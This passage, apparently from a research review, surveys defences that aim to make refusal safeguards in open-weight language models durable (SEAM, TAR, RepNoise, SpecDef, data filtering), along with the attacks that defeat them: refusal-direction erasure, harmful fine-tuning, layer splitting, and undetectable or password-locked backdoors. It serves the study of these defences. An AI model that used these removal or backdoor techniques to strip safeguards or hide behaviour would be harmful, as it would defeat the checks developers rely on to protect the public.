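SEAM, a 2025 defence, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions:

$$L_{\text{self-destruct}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},\, \nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When they are opposed, a small step of harmful training raises the loss on ordinary tasks, according to the one-step approximation that Zhan and colleagues applied to backdoors. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals.

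This design directly tries to entangle the safeguard with useful abilities. But the penalty applies only to an attacker who follows the harmful gradient, so it doesn't affect one who erases a direction, which requires no gradient steps.

### How the defences fared in other tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, two defences that their designers had described as resistant to fine-tuning. The paper tested the version of TAR that restricts knowledge relevant to biological weapons, not the version that protects refusal. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful questions towards random noise.

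Small changes to the original tests overturned the results. The TAR model began with about 25% accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the designers' attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. For each attack, at least one run raised accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model. At two of the three learning rates they tried on the RepNoise model, the worst of five runs made it almost as harmful as a model without the defence.

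The original evaluation of TAR covered 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same fine-tuning approach and dataset with different settings. It also reported an average over all 28. An attacker needs only one success, so the worst result is a better measure of durability than the average.

Both defences were meant to remove harmful information but apparently only suppressed it. Qi and colleagues restored much of it by training on data that didn't contain it. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. TAR also had side effects that its designers' tests had missed. The protected model became too cautious about harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of tasks, and answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

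Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and the refusal version of TAR against two simple methods that involve no further training, one of which erases the refusal direction. Harmful compliance in the protected models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the set of prompts. One TAR model started higher, already complying with 29% of one set of prompts.

These figures overstate how often a single tampered model would comply. For each prompt, Kuo and colleagues tried many edited copies of the model and counted a success if any complied. With one copy chosen in advance, the SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 58%, 84% and 8% of three sets of prompts, compared with 73%, 96% and 93% when any copy could count. TAR resisted better, but its results are uncertain because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the same full search on one set of prompts.

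SEAM did little even against the attack it was designed for. Fine-tuning on harmful data succeeded 73.4% of the time with SEAM and 76.6% without it, while TAR lowered the rate to 50.4%. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset from the one its designers used, which may have weakened it. They also combined TAR with ART, which lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43.0% and of direction removal to 67.0%. Combining the two defences helped, but the model was still far from safe.

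The next table compares results from researchers who did not design the defence they tested. It shows attack success, or the average harm score, after the estimated refusal direction is removed, first for the undefended model and then for the protected one.

| Defence | Model | Tested by | Undefended → protected | What the defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Llama 3 8B | Muhamed and colleagues | 85.1% → 4.4% | Compliance with harmless lookalikes fell from 94.8% to 60.4% |
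| ReFAT | Qwen2.5 7B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.80 → 0.73 | Almost nothing |
| ART | Qwen2.5 7B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.80 → 0.16 | About two points of answer quality |
| Refusal aliases | Qwen2.5 7B | Brugere and colleagues | 0.80 → 0.04 | Coherent replies fell from 99% to 54%; MMLU from 78% to 66% |
| TAR | Llama 3.1 8B | Kuo and colleagues | 85% → 26% (99% → 83% in another test) | MMLU fell from 68.0% to 47.4% |
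| SEAM | Llama 3.1 8B | Kuo and colleagues | 85% → 73% (99% → 98% in another test) | MMLU fell from 68.0% to 63.0% |

The same defence can clearly perform very differently from one model to another, although the testers had defences of their own to promote, and a defence may do badly on a model that its settings don't suit. Two of the largest reductions, for aliases and for ReFAT in Llama, came with serious damage to the model's usefulness, which a count of harmful answers alone would not show.

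Stronger attacks reduced the gains further. When Muhamed and colleagues kept re-estimating the refusal direction in the ReFAT version of Llama, attacks succeeded up to 60% of the time, though the model's answers also became much worse. An automated search over weight edits succeeded 85.3% of the time, almost as often as on the undefended model (88.7%). A defence that stops one attack almost completely may also do little against another. RepBend, which uses training to reshape the model's internal representations, held the same search to a 1.3% success rate, but attacks that re-estimated the direction succeeded 58% of the time.

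Some of these defences damage the model, which also gives an attacker a reason to start from a different one. But removing refusals from a protected model may do little further damage. Erasing the refusal direction lowered SEAM's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, and TAR's score rose by one point. Neither defence had tied refusal to the abilities an attacker would want to keep.

Attackers could also evade backdoor defences, using decoy neurons against pruning and large triggers against Neural Cleanse, because they could study each defence before planting the backdoor. Someone who downloads a protected model can likewise study it for as long as they like before choosing an attack.

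For this reason, Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

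## Can a safeguard in open weights be made unremovable?

Cryptographers try to prove that breaking a system would take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers have proved results of this kind about hidden backdoors, but the proofs depend on secrets, which refusal training can't rely on. Researchers have also tried to make harmful fine-tuning too slow to be practical, but there is a general way around these attempts. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is the most durable option so far, though researchers now dispute how much protection it gives.

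### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

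Their first construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with a public key. The attacker treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z, then adds a signature checker to the original model h:

$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

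A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. This assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Someone who reads the weights still can't produce a trigger, but may notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of them has a single hidden layer of cosines:

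$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers g and b at random and learns only the weights w. The attacker does the same but draws g and b from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and the decision flips. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern cryptography relies on these problems being hard.

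This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees both an altered input and the original can subtract one from the other to get the key. The proof also doesn't cover language models, whose developers train every layer.

### A network that gradient descent can't change

The same paper has a result that looks more useful for refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into another that computes the same function, is of similar size and has one extra layer, but never changes under gradient descent. For every weight w and every loss ℓ:

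$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = 0$$

The idea is to build error correction into the weights, so that changing any single weight has no effect. In a simple version, the model stores three copies of a weight and uses the middle value. If all three are 5 and one changes to 5.1, the middle value is still 5. The gradient measures the effect of changing each copy separately, so here it is zero, and training doesn't change the copies.

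A developer could in principle apply this conversion to a model trained to refuse, and ordinary fine-tuning would not change its refusals. But the theorem covers only gradient descent on the network as the developer delivers it. An attacker who notices the copies could merge them and fine-tune the ordinary network that results. An attacker could also erase the refusal direction, which requires no gradient descent. The conversion would also stop everyone else from fine-tuning the model, and fine-tuning is a main reason people download open-weight models.

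### Secrets that refusal can't have

Undetectability doesn't help refusal, because refusal's trigger is public. A developer could instead try making the model answer dangerous questions only when the request carries a valid signature, which no one could guess. But the ability to answer would still be in the weights, so an attacker could cut out the signature checker, or train the model to answer without a signature, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, might make a backdoor harder to remove without ruining the model. They offer this only as a possible direction, and note that current obfuscation guarantees are too weak to make the backdoor undetectable.

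A developer also could not train such a lock into a model from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good detector. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

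Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theory. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the trigger as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The result applies to recognising a trigger, not removing the behaviour, and it assumes that the defender can get labelled examples, as someone attacking refusal training can.

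### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove an undetectable backdoor just by querying the model. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that a problem's answer at one point can be worked out from its answers at random points.

A simple case is a rule f that takes a weighted sum of whole numbers, with the arithmetic wrapping round as on a clock. For any random r:

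$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

The defender runs the model on x + r and r, where r is random, instead of on x, which may contain a trigger. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so neither preserves the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the answer computed from the two outputs is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever x contained. A majority vote over several values of r reduces the error further.

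The method depends on a pattern in the correct answers, and no known formula turns answers to random questions into the answer to a harmful one. The method therefore gives attackers no obvious way to bypass refusal. It doesn't help developers protect refusal either, but it shows that hiding a behaviour perfectly wouldn't make it permanent.

### Slowing harmful fine-tuning

A developer might settle for making harmful fine-tuning too slow to be worthwhile. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for a single change, made before release, that maximises the number of training steps an attacker needs. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a new model or distil the released one.

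Their analysis starts from standard results about optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients is sure to come within ε of the minimum once the number of steps k satisfies:

$$k \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

Here θ₀ is the released weights, θ_* is the weights the attacker wants, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The distance between the two sets of weights is usually small in fine-tuning, and defences that tried to increase it have failed. That leaves L. (This formula gives a number of steps that is always enough. A larger L weakens that assurance, but doesn't by itself prove that a particular attack will be slow.)

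Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Any step size above 0.000002 makes training diverge in the first direction. With a step size of 0.000001, each step covers a millionth of the remaining distance to the minimum in the second direction, so covering 90% takes about 2.3 million steps.

To create such curvature on purpose, Rosati and colleagues use a lower limit on the largest singular value σ₁ of H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives:

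$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; a\,c\,\cos\phi\,\cos\psi \;\cdot\; \sigma_1(B)$$

B is one of the model's weight matrices, and its largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The numbers a and c are similar stretching factors for other parts of the network, and the cosines measure how well B lines up with those parts. Unless a, c or one of the cosines is close to zero, enlarging B increases the curvature of the loss.

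SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of chosen matrices by a factor α and inserts an extra layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. With a single weight of 2 and α = 1,000,000, the calculation 2x becomes 0.000001 × (2,000,000x). The output is the same, but small changes to the 0.000001 now have enormous effects on it.

Harmful fine-tuning normally pushed Llama 3.1 8B past a 60% harmfulness score within 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 1,000,000, training broke the model within about 10 steps in every run at all five learning rates. In a related test, three optimisers designed to cope with curvature also failed against strong enough versions of SpecDef. Before any tampering, SpecDef changed the model's benchmark scores by at most about one point. Ten earlier methods for removing hazardous knowledge, including a version of TAR, all failed at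 some learning rates. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning because it makes all training unstable.

### The way round

An attacker who recognises SpecDef can simply multiply the extra layers back into their neighbours. A developer might disguise the layers better, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack remains. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1)n layers is enough to achieve:

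$$\max_i \sigma_1(\theta_i) \;\le\; M^{1/k}$$

For example, the attacker can split one layer that stretches its input by a factor of 1,000,000 into three that each stretch it by 100. If the attacker splits a layer into k layers, the resources required grow in proportion to k, while the stretch per layer falls to the kth root of the developer's multiplier.

The researchers tried this on SmolLM2, a chat model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. At α = 100,000, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger to fine-tune away its refusals. At α = 10,000,000, it had to be ten times larger, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The extra memory and time would matter more for a very large model, but they would mainly deter attackers with little money or skill.

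The researchers also argue that no similar defence can withstand this attack. If the training data and the network's other components can't amplify signals without limit, only the weight matrices can produce unlimited curvature, and an attacker can always split them. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks and extends to common designs under further assumptions. It doesn't rule out defences that work in some other way.

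For refusal, there is an even simpler way round. SpecDef leaves the model's function unchanged, so erasing the refusal direction should still work.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods so far try to guard an ability that the model has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from acquiring it. They filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the pretraining data, in two stages:

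1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on such topics. A simple search then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of them.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

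They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which asks four-option questions on topics that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version without the options.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers to try to teach them the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous topics.

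Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computation is not much of a barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be getting good training data, since WMDP and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtered models could still use information in their prompts, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied abstract. Training models on false biology protected them no better than filtering alone.

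### Filtering out bad behaviour

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from a 2025 study of "safety pretraining" by Maini and colleagues, who had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing a few examples could still break their safeguards.

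O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, a developer can't make refusal durable by removing examples of compliance, because a model learns to answer questions from almost all of its training data.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available and says that a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. It cites the study by Maini and colleagues as part of the evidence that filtered models resist tampering, but the later tests of those models don't support that conclusion.

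### Does missing knowledge guarantee resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the results for knowledge as well. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), they argue that a model that contains no information about a task can still learn it almost at once.

Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, which predicts ax. The input x is 1 or −1, and the right answer is always x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always predicts 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss and one training step of size 1 are:

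$$\ell(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = 0 - (0-1) = 1$$

The model now performs perfectly, which disproves any universal rule that missing information makes learning slow. We can infer little from this about how long it takes to learn virology, where the answer is not already in the input.

The paper's main experiment uses the *Deep Ignorance* models. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by multiplying them together. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α therefore changes nothing in the output:

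$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

Rescaling does change how the model learns. With α = 8, plain gradient descent moves the queries 64 times less and the keys 64 times more, relative to their size. The researchers rescaled two models and fine-tuned each on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, keeping 100 questions for testing. The table gives results over three runs.

| Model | α | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, test questions |
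|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model, which had lost no knowledge, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artefact of how the weights represent the model.

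The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. By the paper's reasoning, a fair comparison should use the fastest version of each model, but the researchers never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on the test questions than the ordinary unfiltered model. With only 100 test questions and three runs, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

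The attack also differed greatly from the original. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested on questions whose answers are hard to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained directly on the questions and used the full set, where a model can improve by learning what correct options look like. Two of the four final test scores are below the 46% a model would get by always picking the longest answer.

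Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report a similar result without rescaling in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*. The strong-filter model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate they tried, but had reached only 48% after 510 steps at a rate three times lower. So the 10,000-step figure depends heavily on the test and the training settings, and doesn't guarantee that other attacks will take as long.

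The October paper makes a stronger case against judging deletion by relearning speed. In another experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news articles, then removed its ability to tell two of the categories apart. The modified model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the distinction. A pretrained model that had never learned the sorting task took only 75, although it was much worse at the categories the modified model had kept. In one run, rescaling the modified model's queries and keys cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25. A model may therefore relearn quickly because of general skills rather than suppressed knowledge, or slowly only because its weights are hard to train.

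### No withheld ability to release

Whatever its exact strength, filtering protects a model in a different way from refusal. A harmful answer is useful only if the model both complies and knows the answer:

$$P(\text{useful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

Refusal training lowers the chance that a model complies with a dangerous question, but mostly leaves alone the chance that its answer is correct. If a model complies with 5% of dangerous biology questions and would get 60% of them right, it gives a useful answer 3% of the time. An attacker who raises compliance to 95% raises that figure to 57% without teaching the model any biology. Filtering training data lowers the chance of a correct answer, so an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but gives bad answers.

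A backdoor, like refusal training, leaves the behaviour it suppresses in the model. Removing the backdoor lets the ordinary behaviour appear on triggered prompts too. Password-locked models are the clearest case, since a single good example could release most of a hidden skill. When a model has never learned something, the attacker has to supply the missing information through training data or the prompt.

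Filtering training data can't replace refusal. It suits dangers that depend on specialised facts most users don't need. Writing a threatening letter or a convincing scam takes only ordinary language skills, which a developer can't leave out. A capable model may also work out some of the missing facts from related science left in the data. A filtered model's refusals on every other subject are as easy to remove as before.
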